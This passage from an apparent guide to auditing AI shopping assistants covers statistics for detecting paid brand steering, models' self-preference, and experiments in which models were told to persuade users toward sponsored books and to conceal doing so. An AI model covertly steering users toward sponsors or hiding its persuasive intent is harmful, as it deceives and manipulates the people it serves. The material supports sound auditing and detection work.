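| Median log-odds of the panel (15%) | −1.74 |
| Difference | 1.33 |
| Spread of the panel (1.48 × 0.33) | 0.5 |
| Score | 2.7 |

A difference of 1.33 means that the assistant's odds of recommending Brand A are about 3.8 times those of the median model. Its score of 2.7 spreads is below 3.5, a threshold that Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggested for scores of this kind in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*. The assistant would reach 3.5 only if it recommended Brand A in about half of its answers. The panel's scores are another reason for caution, since its 35% model scores 2.3 by the same measure and its 4% model scores −2.9.

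The median and the MAD protect the score against a bad panel member. If the 35% model were steered and recommended Brand A 95% of the time, neither figure would change. The panel's ordinary standard deviation would rise from 0.73 to 1.65, making another steered model harder to detect.

Log-odds are infinite when a model recommends the brand in none or all of its answers, so the auditor adds 0.5 to both the count of answers with the brand and the count without it. If most of the panel never recommends the brand, the MAD in the denominator is zero. The auditor should set a minimum spread in advance, because otherwise a single mention of an obscure kettle could produce a very large score.

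In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested programming models with the published measure most similar to this score. They compared ten models whose developers sell or are closely tied to cloud services with three reference models that have no such tie. They used the average of the three instead of a median, and checked that their significant findings kept the same direction under every possible subset of the three. An auditor with a small panel should run the same check.

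### Where the panel misleads

The subtraction removes any bias that the audited model shares with the whole panel. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. Tesla was among the top five recommendations in 92%, 91% and 89% of their answers about electric cars, respectively. If Tesla had paid for GPT-4o's 92%, comparing it with a panel of the other two models would have shown almost nothing, because the score is only about 0.6 with a spread of 0.5.

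Models built by a supplier's competitors can still share a bias towards that supplier. Seven models tested in *The Invisible Hand* (2025) used Google's services in more than 78% of the programs they wrote for speech recognition.

Outside data can sometimes expose a shared bias. Rienecker and colleagues found that the ten best-selling running shoe brands were split almost evenly between the United States, Europe and Asia, while the models' top suggestions were mostly American. But sales don't measure quality, and an auditor still can't tell from a shared bias towards American shoes whether anyone paid for it. Shared training methods could make the problem worse. Parikh's result suggests that GPT-4o's preferences can pass to other models when it judges their training data, so a commercial bias in a popular judge might spread to half the panel. Nobody has shown this happening with a paid preference.

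The opposite failure is to flag a model that is unusual but has not been steered. In Parikh's one-word survey, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it had to name a cheese and "mango" all eight times it had to name a fruit, while most other models favoured cheddar and apple. Claude Sonnet 5, from the same developer and generation, was much closer to the rest. Presumably no commercial steering was involved, but if mango were a brand, Fable 5 would get a very high panel score for it.

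Tone also varies without commercial steering. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that when recommending products, ChatGPT stated a personal preference ("my pick") in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini. An auditor who scored endorsements instead of product mentions would flag most of ChatGPT's recommendations.

She can partly correct for this by also scoring the suspected model on things without a seller, such as fruit and trees. This would help with a model like Phi-4, which 32% of the time gave an answer that no other model gave, and is clearly unusual on all kinds of questions. It would help less with Fable 5, whose departures are fewer and very stable, because successful steering would also produce a consistent preference for one brand. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, and how many of the flagged models turn out to be steered depends partly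 on how common unsteered outliers are.

### Do developers' models promote themselves?

The most suspicious figure in Parikh's brand survey concerns AI assistants. When asked to recommend one, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other labs' models. If 15% were also the panel median and the spread were 0.5, Anthropic's models would score 8.4. Anthropic also makes money when people choose Claude, so the outlier coincides with a commercial interest.

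A model may favour a product because of deliberate promotion, but it may also favour whatever it has been told it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match the names of two chatbots with good and bad words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched the words in favour of GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the API, where no system prompt told it which model it was, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Adding one line stating that it was ChatGPT raised this to 94%, while a line stating that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%. Models even favoured "Kingo", an invented chatbot, when the system prompt said they were Kingo.

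No company trained GPT-4o to promote Kingo or, presumably, Gemini, so self-preference can arise without commercial intent. However, these were older models, and they were matching words rather than giving advice. Lehr and colleagues found smaller effects, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, in more realistic tasks such as rating a medical chatbot or a job candidate who had praised one of the models.

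There are also more mundane explanations. Somebody who asks Claude to recommend an AI assistant is already talking to one, so Claude is a fairly natural answer. Anthropic's training material may also contain more about Claude than other labs' material does.

An auditor could separate some of these explanations by changing the identity in the system prompt. If another lab's model recommends Claude about 90% of the time when told that it is Claude, identity alone is enough to produce Parikh's figure. She could also give Anthropic's models a false identity. If their recommendations change to match, they prefer whichever model they are told they are, rather than Claude by name. If they still recommend Claude, the result is harder to interpret, because newer models may have learned their identity in training and ignore the false one. She should first ask them which model they are. Neither test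 would clear Anthropic completely, since a developer profits from self-preference whatever its cause and could leave it in place.

Evidence on developers' other products is mixed. Parikh found no general favouritism towards these products, and Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. This is evidence against Google having a policy of promoting everything it sells. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has no well-known search engine or browser to promote.

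Catal and colleagues found the reverse in programming. Six of their ten models chose their own developer's or partner's cloud services significantly more often than the reference models did. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it grew to 39.2 points when that model worked as an agent, building a whole project in several steps. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services less often than the reference models when it answered directly but more often when it worked as an agent, and a deliberate policy would probably have been more consistent. Catal and colleagues warn against reading any of these gaps as evidence of intent, and a company's models may simply have been trained on more of its technical documentation.

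Older figures show that a developer's past record is a poor guide to its later models. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested models from 2024 and earlier with prompts written to provoke bias towards the developer's own brand. They found it in 64% of GPT-4's answers and in 10–22% of those from four Claude models. Those results made a 92% score for Anthropic's models two years later seem unlikely, although the two tests used different questions. Kran and colleagues concluded that developers had explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, but a count of biased answers cannot show that.

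Even if Anthropic did intend the 92%, it might not always be hidden commercial steering. Someone using Claude on Anthropic's own website can see whose product is giving the recommendation, as in the kitchen shop. But the same model may also run under another name inside an office software package, where a user who asks which AI service to buy has no way of knowing that the assistant is recommending itself.

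## Designing and sizing the test

Suppose an electronics comparison site runs a shopping assistant, and an auditor suspects that a headphone maker, Brand H, is paying to be recommended. She asks the assistant for headphones 20 times and gets Brand H in four answers. As a reference, she asks the same model without the site's system prompt 20 times and gets Brand H in two. This difference could easily be chance, because two assistants that each recommended Brand H 15% of the time would differ by at least two answers in about half of such tests. She needs many more answers, and the site's system prompt must be the only difference between how the two sets are collected.

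### The drug advertisement experiment

A team led by Mahmud Omar and Girish Nadkarni at Mount Sinai in New York published a good template for such a comparison, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The team gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). Each case came either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the patient's details and the treatment options unchanged. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers with the advertisement and 35% without it.

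The models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with advertising and 35% of the time in the control condition, without it. They had four drugs to choose from, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's summary of the paper (Jeannot, 2026). An even choice would have picked the advertised drug 25% of the time, so the models already leaned towards these drugs without advertising. Without the control condition, a reader might have compared 47.6% with 25% and put the effect of advertising at about 23 percentage points instead of 12.7.

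The models differed widely around that average. Jeannot reports a rise of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models, 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug's share of answers rose from 0% to 100%. An auditor who pooled results from several assistants could easily report an effect size that is wrong for every one of them.

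A test that checked only whether the recommended drugs were clinically appropriate would have missed most of this influence, because the advertisements mainly shifted choices among appropriate drugs and did not clearly increase recommendations of poor ones. Reading the answers would not have helped much either, since only 29.9% of the free-text answers mentioned the advertisement.

The researchers put the advertisement directly into the model's input, so their result shows what happens when advertising text reaches a model. It doesn't show whether such text reaches the model in ChatGPT, where OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from answers. The researchers could also add and remove the advertisement themselves, but the headphone auditor can't add or remove a payment.

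### From real requests to counted brands

The auditor starts with real requests, such as "good cheap headphones for gym", because a steered assistant may treat tidier questions differently. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A model flagged 3,432 possible requests for buying advice, and human annotators confirmed 2,528 of the 2,839 that they labelled. The researchers ultimately used 117 requests, which had a median length of eight words, and kept the original spelling. The people in those collections are unusually interested in technology, so their requests are a better guide to how people phrase things than to what shoppers in general ask about. The auditor should finalize her list of headphone requests before she sees any answers.

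She then sends each request, word for word, to both the assistant and the reference. These main paired prompts show whether the assistant recommends Brand H more often than the reference does, but not whether the name is the cause.

To test the effect of the brand name, she writes a second set of pairs of prompts, each listing five headphones with their prices and specifications. In one version, Brand H's name is on £120 headphones with 30 hours of battery life. In the other, it is swapped with a rival's name. She invents the model numbers because the assistant may know the real specifications. Chu and Hou, who used invented brands, had a model generate 30 candidate names for each type of product and dropped any that the tested models seemed to recognise.

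Unsteered models also favour famous names, so she runs the same swap on the reference. If Brand H's name adds 25 points in the assistant and 20 in the reference, the site's system prompt accounts for at most about 5 points. Models can also favour whatever comes first in a list, so with five headphones, she uses five rotations to put each one in every position once.

She sends every request several times, always in a new session with no history, and alternates between the assistant and the reference. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for each question and ran the full list three times, reshuffling it before each pass.

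Next she has to extract the brand names from the answers, and simple software can do this badly. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for audits that ask a model the same question many times, describes a program that searched for the accounting firm EY as a string of letters. It found EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because those letters occur inside many ordinary words. A corrected search found it in 437. A similar problem arises with headphones, since "Beats" is both a brand and a common verb.

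Language models can do the extraction instead, but they disagree too. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models and counted a recommendation only when both found it. On average, about two thirds of the brands found by at least one judge were found by both. Counting only the agreed brands misses some real recommendations, but this does little harm if it misses them equally in both sets of answers. The auditor should therefore hide from the judges which set an answer belongs to and check a sample from each set by hand.

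In the end, she compares the share of answers that recommend Brand H. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) uses a similar measure called Brand Recommendation Probability. Brand H's position in the list would be a worse measure because the lists vary so much between runs. Rand Fishkin of the marketing research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had volunteers run 12 prompts, including one about headphones, a total of 2,961 times. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100 for both ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Search Engine Land concluded from the same research that ranking positions are practically meaningless, but that the share of answers mentioning a brand may still be informative when measured over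 many prompts and runs.

### Why answers vary

The auditor could ask one question 740 times or 740 questions once. Both give her 740 answers, but the second set is much stronger evidence. Żatuchin divides the variation in answers roughly as follows:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}} + \sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{version, time}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interactions}}$$

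Here *Y* is something the auditor measures in an answer, such as the number of brands it names. Sampling variation arises because the model draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. Repeating a prompt averages out only this variation; the rest stays the same however often she repeats it, unless the model changes while she is collecting answers.

Answers to the same request vary a good deal from sampling alone. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a request to ChatGPT, the products that appeared in both answers made up on average 17.8% of all the products in either. The figure was 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for Google's AI Overviews. These figures are too low, because "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" counted as different products.

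Phrasing can matter even more. Jack and colleagues took about 20 buying questions, such as "best CRM" (software for managing customer relations), and wrote about five variants of each. They ran these on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, and measured the overlap between two sets of recommendations with the Jaccard index. This is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either. If two lists of five brands share three, their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

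| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50–0.61 |
| Same prompt, other company's model | 0.33 |
| Reworded prompt ("best CRM", "top CRM") | 0.29 |
| Prompt with a new condition, such as a country or company size | 0.14 |

Changing "best" to "top" altered the recommendations about as much as switching to another company's model did. Increasing the reasoning effort changed the overlap by at most 0.05 in either direction. The last row is less surprising, since a small software company may well need a different product. The main weakness is the small number of questions, which gives the estimate of 0.29 a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.36. Jack and colleagues also collected everything within single days, mostly for English-speaking markets. They work for a company, Unusual, and their paper criticises the brand-tracking tools that other companies sell.

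The result seems to conflict with Parikh's finding that rewording a question rarely changed a model's most common brand, but both can be right. The most common brand may stay on top while the names below it change. Jack and colleagues' models were also searching the web, where a different query brings up different pages. The auditor should expect phrasing to matter for Brand H, which the reference recommends only 10% of the time.

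Suppose an auditor asks "best headphones for the gym" 100 times and gets Brand H in 60 answers. She now has a fairly precise estimate of how often the assistant recommends Brand H for that prompt, but with a different wording, or a question about long flights, the rate might be 5%. Because all 100 answers come from the same prompt, an analysis that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty about headphone questions in general.

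### What five runs can detect

Many brand audits ask each question five times. Żatuchin simulated the smallest version of such an audit, with one model, one prompt and two conditions of five runs each. A standard rank test detected a large effect only 15–19% of the time. A large effect here means that an answer from one condition names more brands than an answer from the other about 74% of the time, assuming no ties. Detecting a large effect 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition, and a medium effect needed 30 or more. With three runs per condition, the rank test can never reach 5% significance, because even perfect separation would occur by chance 10% of the time.

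These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version recommended 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmation and 15 to 20 for rigorous studies. In the correction notice, Żatuchin withdraws those tiers because the analysis code had replaced the study data with synthetic data. Another result in the first version relied on a field that counted the word "Research" instead of brands. The first version also gave power figures for single prompts that no code in the project produced. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product, and all five reanalysed datasets come from Żatuchin's research group. The new power figures are less exposed to these problems because they come from a simulation that another statistician can repeat.

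In place of fixed tiers, the corrected protocol starts with a pilot of about ten runs per prompt and then calculates the number needed:

$$n = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance between repeats of one prompt}}{\text{variance between prompts}}$$

The number of runs needed for 80% of the variance in the measured averages to reflect real differences between prompts depends heavily on the prompts. For 250 different questions, one run each was enough. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the estimate was 56 runs, with a 95% interval that starts at 19 and has no finite upper limit. Żatuchin also tested the method behind these estimates on three datasets from other teams. It predicted their reliability in 37 of 39 cases, but none of those datasets concerned brands.

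The auditor can use the rule to work out how many repeats she needs to distinguish one prompt from another. She needs a separate power calculation for testing whether the assistant differs from its reference.

### How many answers the headphone case needs

The significance level is the false positive rate that the auditor accepts, usually 5%. Power is the sensitivity of the test to a difference of a given size, usually 80%. If the reference recommends Brand H with probability *p*₁ and the assistant with probability *p*₂, the number of independent answers she needs from each is

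$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p̄* is the average of the two probabilities, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 20%, this gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.505 + 0.84 \times 0.5)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 199$$

Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,840 answers from each side, 19 times as many as detecting a rise five times as large. An auditor with 199 answers from each side would detect the two-point rise only about one time in ten. Two points could still be worth a lot of money to a headphone maker, so she shouldn't clear the assistant just because she found no effect. She should report the range of effects she can't rule out from her data.

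All of this assumes independent answers. If she sends each request *m* times, she has to multiply the requirement by what statisticians call the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The within-prompt correlation *ρ* is 0 if repeats of one request vary as much as answers to different requests, and 1 if a request always gets the same answer. With ten repeats of each request and a correlation of 0.3, *D* is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The table applies this to a rise from 10% to 20%.

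| Repeats per request | Multiplier | Different requests needed | Answers from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 199 | 199 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 130 | 260 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 88 | 440 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 74 | 740 |

Repeats are a poor substitute for new requests. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of repeats of one request gives only as much information as 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent answers, so she needs at least 60 requests. The drug advertisement study has the same limit: it collected 258,559 answers, about 650 for each combination of model and case, but its evidence about medicine in general still comes from 33 cases.

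The 0.3 is an assumption that she could check with a pilot, and the real value could be much higher. In Żatuchin's data on 250 different questions, 84% of the variation in the number of brands lay between combinations of model and question. If recommendations of Brand H varied the same way, ten repeats would multiply the number of answers she needs by about 8.5.

Paired prompts work in the other direction. If Brand H does well on gym requests and badly on office requests in both the assistant and the reference, that variation cancels out when she subtracts one from the other. The multiplier then becomes approximately

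$$D = 1 - \rho + m\rho(1-r)$$

where *r* is the correlation between a request's true rate in the assistant and its true rate in the reference. With *r* at 0.8, ten repeats multiply the requirement by 1.3 instead of 3.7, and 26 requests would do instead of 74. But *r* will be low if the site promotes Brand H only for certain requests, such as those that mention travel. Until she has pilot data, 3.7 is the safer figure.

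Suppose she sends each of 74 requests ten times to the assistant and ten times to the reference, and finds Brand H in 19% of the assistant's answers and 10% of the reference's. For each request, she subtracts the reference's rate from the assistant's, which gives 74 differences averaging 9 points. If their standard deviation is 24 points, the standard error is 24/√74, or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 3.4 to 14.6 points. If she had treated all 1,480 answers as independent, the interval would have run from 5.4 to 12.6 points, which is too narrow. The whole test would cost about $7.40 at the average price of half a cent per answer that Żatuchin assumes, so finding 74 distinct headphone requests is likely to be harder than paying for the answers.

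### Testing many brands at once

The probability of a difference this large by chance is about 0.002. That is good evidence of steering if the brand was chosen before the test, but in a scan of 1,000 brands, about two unsteered ones should show a difference this large.

The Bonferroni correction limits false flags by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 brands, each brand needs a p-value of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, or less to be flagged, which keeps the chance of even one false flag at or below 5%. Brand H, with a p-value of 0.002, would not be flagged.

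The stricter threshold raises *z*<sub>α</sub> from 1.96 to 4.06, which only about triples the required sample. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 610 independent answers from each side instead of 199. However, most of 1,000 brands will appear in far fewer than 10% of answers, and testing rare brands takes far more data.

| True rise in recommendations | One brand, named in advance | 1,000 brands with Bonferroni |
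|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 199 | 610 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,841 | 11,738 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,319 | 7,085 |

These figures also assume independent answers. With ten repeats per request and a correlation of 0.3, the 610 becomes about 2,260.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient: it allows some false flags but limits their expected share among all flags, for example to 5%. The auditor sorts the brands by *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance alone), from smallest to largest. With *M* brands, she finds the largest rank *k* for which the *p*-value is at most *k* × 0.05/*M*, and flags that brand and every brand ranked before it. Here is an invented example with ten headphone brands. The five not shown all have *p*-values above 0.05.

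| Rank | *p*-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni flags two brands and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, but some of the four may only have lost recommendations to another brand. If the assistant recommends one brand per answer and Brand H gains 10 percentage points, its rivals together lose 10, and a two-sided test can flag them too. This competition also makes the tests dependent, and Benjamini and Hochberg first proved their guarantee for independent tests. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence, but with 1,000 brands it makes each threshold about 7.5 times smaller.

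Benjamini-Hochberg is probably the better choice for a first search, because the auditor can retest a brand flagged by mistake but won't return to one she missed. She can then collect answers to new requests for the few flagged brands and correct for multiple testing across only those brands.

### Checking that the model stayed the same

A developer can update a model, or change how it runs, without changing its name. If the auditor tests the assistant on Monday and the reference on Thursday, an update on Wednesday can look just like steering. Alternating between the assistant and the reference largely prevents this. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared websites with APIs, they sent each question to the API a median of 0.17 seconds after capturing the website's answer.

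Alternating doesn't help if the site changes only its own system prompt halfway through, so she should also compare early answers with late ones. For each request, she can calculate how much Brand H's rate changed between the two halves of the collection period. She then shuffles the "early" and "late" labels within each request several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled labels give an average change at least as large as the real one.

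Some common drift tests raise far too many alarms. Żatuchin tried three of them on another team's data, in which ChatGPT had answered the same questions 100 times under different personas. A regression test flagged 142 of 180 combinations of persona and politically neutral question, where little should have changed. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of early answers with that of late ones, flagged none of them. It flagged 16% of the combinations with political questions, which suggests some real drift. Żatuchin's own brand data passed the same test, but collecting them took only 36 minutes, and few models change in that time.

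A short collection period reduces drift, but the finding then covers only that period and would miss an advertising campaign that started a week later. Spreading the alternating requests over several days is a reasonable compromise. If results differ between the first and second halves of the period, the auditor should report them separately, since a sudden rise in Brand H's share on a known date may be a useful clue.

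She should also run the whole procedure comparing the reference with itself. There is no steering to find in that comparison, so about 5% of uncorrected tests should come out positive. If many more do, something in the collection, the brand extraction or the statistics is producing false differences, and she has to fix it before she can trust a result about the assistant.

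## Checking the wording of answers

Counting recommendations shows how often an assistant names Brand H, but not how it describes the brand. An assistant could list the same five headphones as its reference and still promote one of them more strongly. Researchers who study fake reviews also started with wording, since the text was often all they had.

In a 2011 experiment that shaped most later work, Myle Ott and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to write 400 glowing reviews of 20 Chicago hotels as if they had stayed there. They compared these with 400 positive TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts, correctly identified which set a review came from nearly 90% of the time. The TripAdvisor reviews had more concrete detail about rooms and location, while the invented ones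 said more about the reason for the trip and who came along.

The two sets of reviews differed in more than honesty. They came from different websites, and presumably only the TripAdvisor reviewers had stayed at the hotels. A classifier could score well by detecting either difference, without recognising lies.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, used smartphone reviews from 1,169 people to separate these differences. Some participants wrote honestly about a phone they had owned, and others wrote the opposite of what they thought of it. Another group reviewed phones they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews marked as verified purchases, with the same ratings and usually of the same phone or another model of the same brand. They then trained a classifier on different combinations of these reviews.

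| How the fake and honest reviews differed | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60% | 70% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66% | 74% |
| Honesty and source website | 87% | 84% |
| Honesty, ownership and source website | 88% | 88% |

Honesty alone was hard to detect, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the classifier's apparent accuracy came from recognising which website a review was from, and it did about as well when both sets were supposed to be honest and differed only in source. The paid participants used the word "smartphone" more, while Amazon customers wrote more about other people, perhaps because they were describing deliveries and refunds. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake despite the verified purchase, but that should have made the two sets harder to tell apart.

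An auditor can easily repeat this mistake. If she trains a classifier on steered answers from a shop's website and unsteered answers from an API, the classifier may learn to recognise the website instead of the steering.

### How accurate wording signals are

The hotel data remained popular anyway. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies in text and found that 74 of 289 reports used the hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues. Only 36 used fully verifiable statements.

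A meta-analysis combined the results of 3,653 classifiers. On an even mix of true and false statements, their average accuracy was 74.4%, with a 95% interval of 71.2% to 77.4%. People who score statements by hand against a checklist are about 70% accurate. If nine in ten statements belonged to one group, the average classifier would be right about 84% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would be right 90% of the time.

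Large language models did 1.2 points worse than simple statistical classifiers, while smaller language models such as BERT did 3.5 points better, possibly because researchers usually train the smaller models for the task but mostly just ask the large ones for a verdict. Testing a classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average, and Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed. Wording signals also did much worse on real Yelp reviews than on the hotel data.

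The meta-analysis covers only lies told by people. Readers have even less evidence for judging reviews written by a model. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 people in the UK judged 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. They were right 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the machine-written reviews fake (the sensitivity) and 34.2% of the real ones (the false positive rate), so a verdict of "fake" carried almost no information.

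Participants tended to distrust praise, so they rejected many real reviews with high ratings. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy. Seven language models, including the one that wrote the fakes, were right between 36% and 50% of the time and caught 9% of the fakes on average. These were leading models in March 2025, and later ones may do better. Fifty reviews is also a small sample of what a model can write.

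### Why to compare products within one answer

An auditor reading a single answer from a shopping assistant has a harder task than those participants, who were trying to tell a person from a machine. The auditor has to tell a steered assistant from an unsteered one, when both may run on the same model and neither has used the products it describes.

The overall tone of an answer mostly reflects the model and the operator's instructions. For example, ChatGPT habitually announces "my pick", and a shop may have asked for a cheerful assistant. An auditor who counted superlatives would flag a cheerful assistant that praises every product equally and miss a dry one that praises only the sponsor's products.

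Comparing the descriptions within one answer removes most of the effect of a model's generally cheerful tone. If an assistant calls Brand H's headphones superb and the other four pairs adequate, that tone can't explain the difference, because the same model wrote all five descriptions for the same customer under the same instructions.

Two innocent explanations remain. Brand H's headphones may be better, which the auditor can rule out by giving the products equal specifications. An assistant will also naturally say more in favour of whichever product it recommends, whether or not anyone paid. The auditor therefore also needs to know how the assistant describes the alternatives when it recommends another brand's headphones.

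### What happened when models promoted books

The best data on such contrasts come from the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. One in five of the books they saw was sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

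Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so sponsored books were on average no better than the others. Any consistent difference in how a model described them must therefore come from its instructions.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
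| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as favoured that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores over everyone in the condition.

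Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference on its own to the rate of sponsored choices, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade had the main effect. Adding labels and a warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. Concealment reduced the rate from 61.2% to 40.7%, a real loss for the sponsor, but 40.7% is still about twice what random choice would give.

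All five models could do this, and none differed significantly from the others in any condition. Among people who used Claude Opus 4.5 with the instruction to persuade, 67.9% chose a sponsored book, yet the same model almost never praised the sponsored flight in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues told the models to prioritise displaying sponsors, while Salvi and colleagues told them to win customers over. An operator who only tells a model which products to show may therefore leave very little trace in its wording.

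Customers' complaints would be a poor way to detect hidden steering, since most customers will never make one. When the assistant concealed its intent, 14.6% of participants reported bias, compared with 10.7% when it described the books neutrally, and that difference isn't statistically significant. But participants who reported bias in the assistant were often right about which books were involved. The books they named were sponsored 80% of the time when the assistant persuaded openly and 68% when it concealed its intent, compared with 24% on the search page. So a complaint that names a particular product is worth following up.

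Users' regret wouldn't be much help in detecting steering either. Participants could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. But the books were free and chosen in one sitting, and people may react differently after paying £120 for headphones.

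Some users even prefer an assistant that advertises to them. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One had no ads, one included personalised ads without saying so, and one labelled its ads. When a participant asked for a diet and exercise plan, for instance, the advertising chatbot suggested a particular calorie-tracking app. Half of the people who got ads, labelled or not, said they hadn't noticed any advertising language.

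The ads made the chatbot 3–4% worse on many tasks, yet many participants preferred its answers and called them friendlier and more helpful. High customer satisfaction therefore doesn't show that an assistant is free of hidden steering. Tang and Shin advise users to be more suspicious when a chatbot mentions a new or little-known product. This advice makes sense because unsteered models strongly favour famous brands, but it won't help when the sponsor is already famous.

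### How the sponsored descriptions differed

To measure the wording, Salvi and colleagues ran the descriptions through LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories and also produces scores such as "clout", which measures how confident a text sounds. They also defined eleven persuasive tactics and had three language models label every description, counting a tactic only when all three models found it. The table shows the figure for sponsored books minus the figure for other books in the same conversation.

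| Feature of the description | Told to persuade | Told to persuade and conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +67 words | +29 words |
| Confidence (0–100 scale) | +23 | +10 |
| Link to the reader's own tastes | +65 points | +33 points |
| Caveats, warnings or lukewarm language | −55 points | −38 points |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 points | −8 points |

With open persuasion, superlatives or emotional praise were also 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and claims about a book's reputation that the catalogue couldn't support were 43 points more common. Clearly false claims were rare, with a gap of only 3 points, so fact-checking would miss nearly all of this persuasion. Adding the "Sponsored" label barely changed how the models wrote.

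Playing down the unsponsored books predicted readers' choices best. In the researchers' statistical model, readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to pick a sponsored book when the language model attached caveats to every unsponsored book and to none of the sponsored ones than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for describing unsponsored books flatly and 11.8 points for linking sponsored books to the reader's tastes.

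Praise had no significant association with choice, but this doesn't show that praise has no effect. Nearly every sponsored book was praised, which leaves little variation to analyse. The models also adapted their tactics to each reader, so readers who were easier to persuade may have prompted more caveats.

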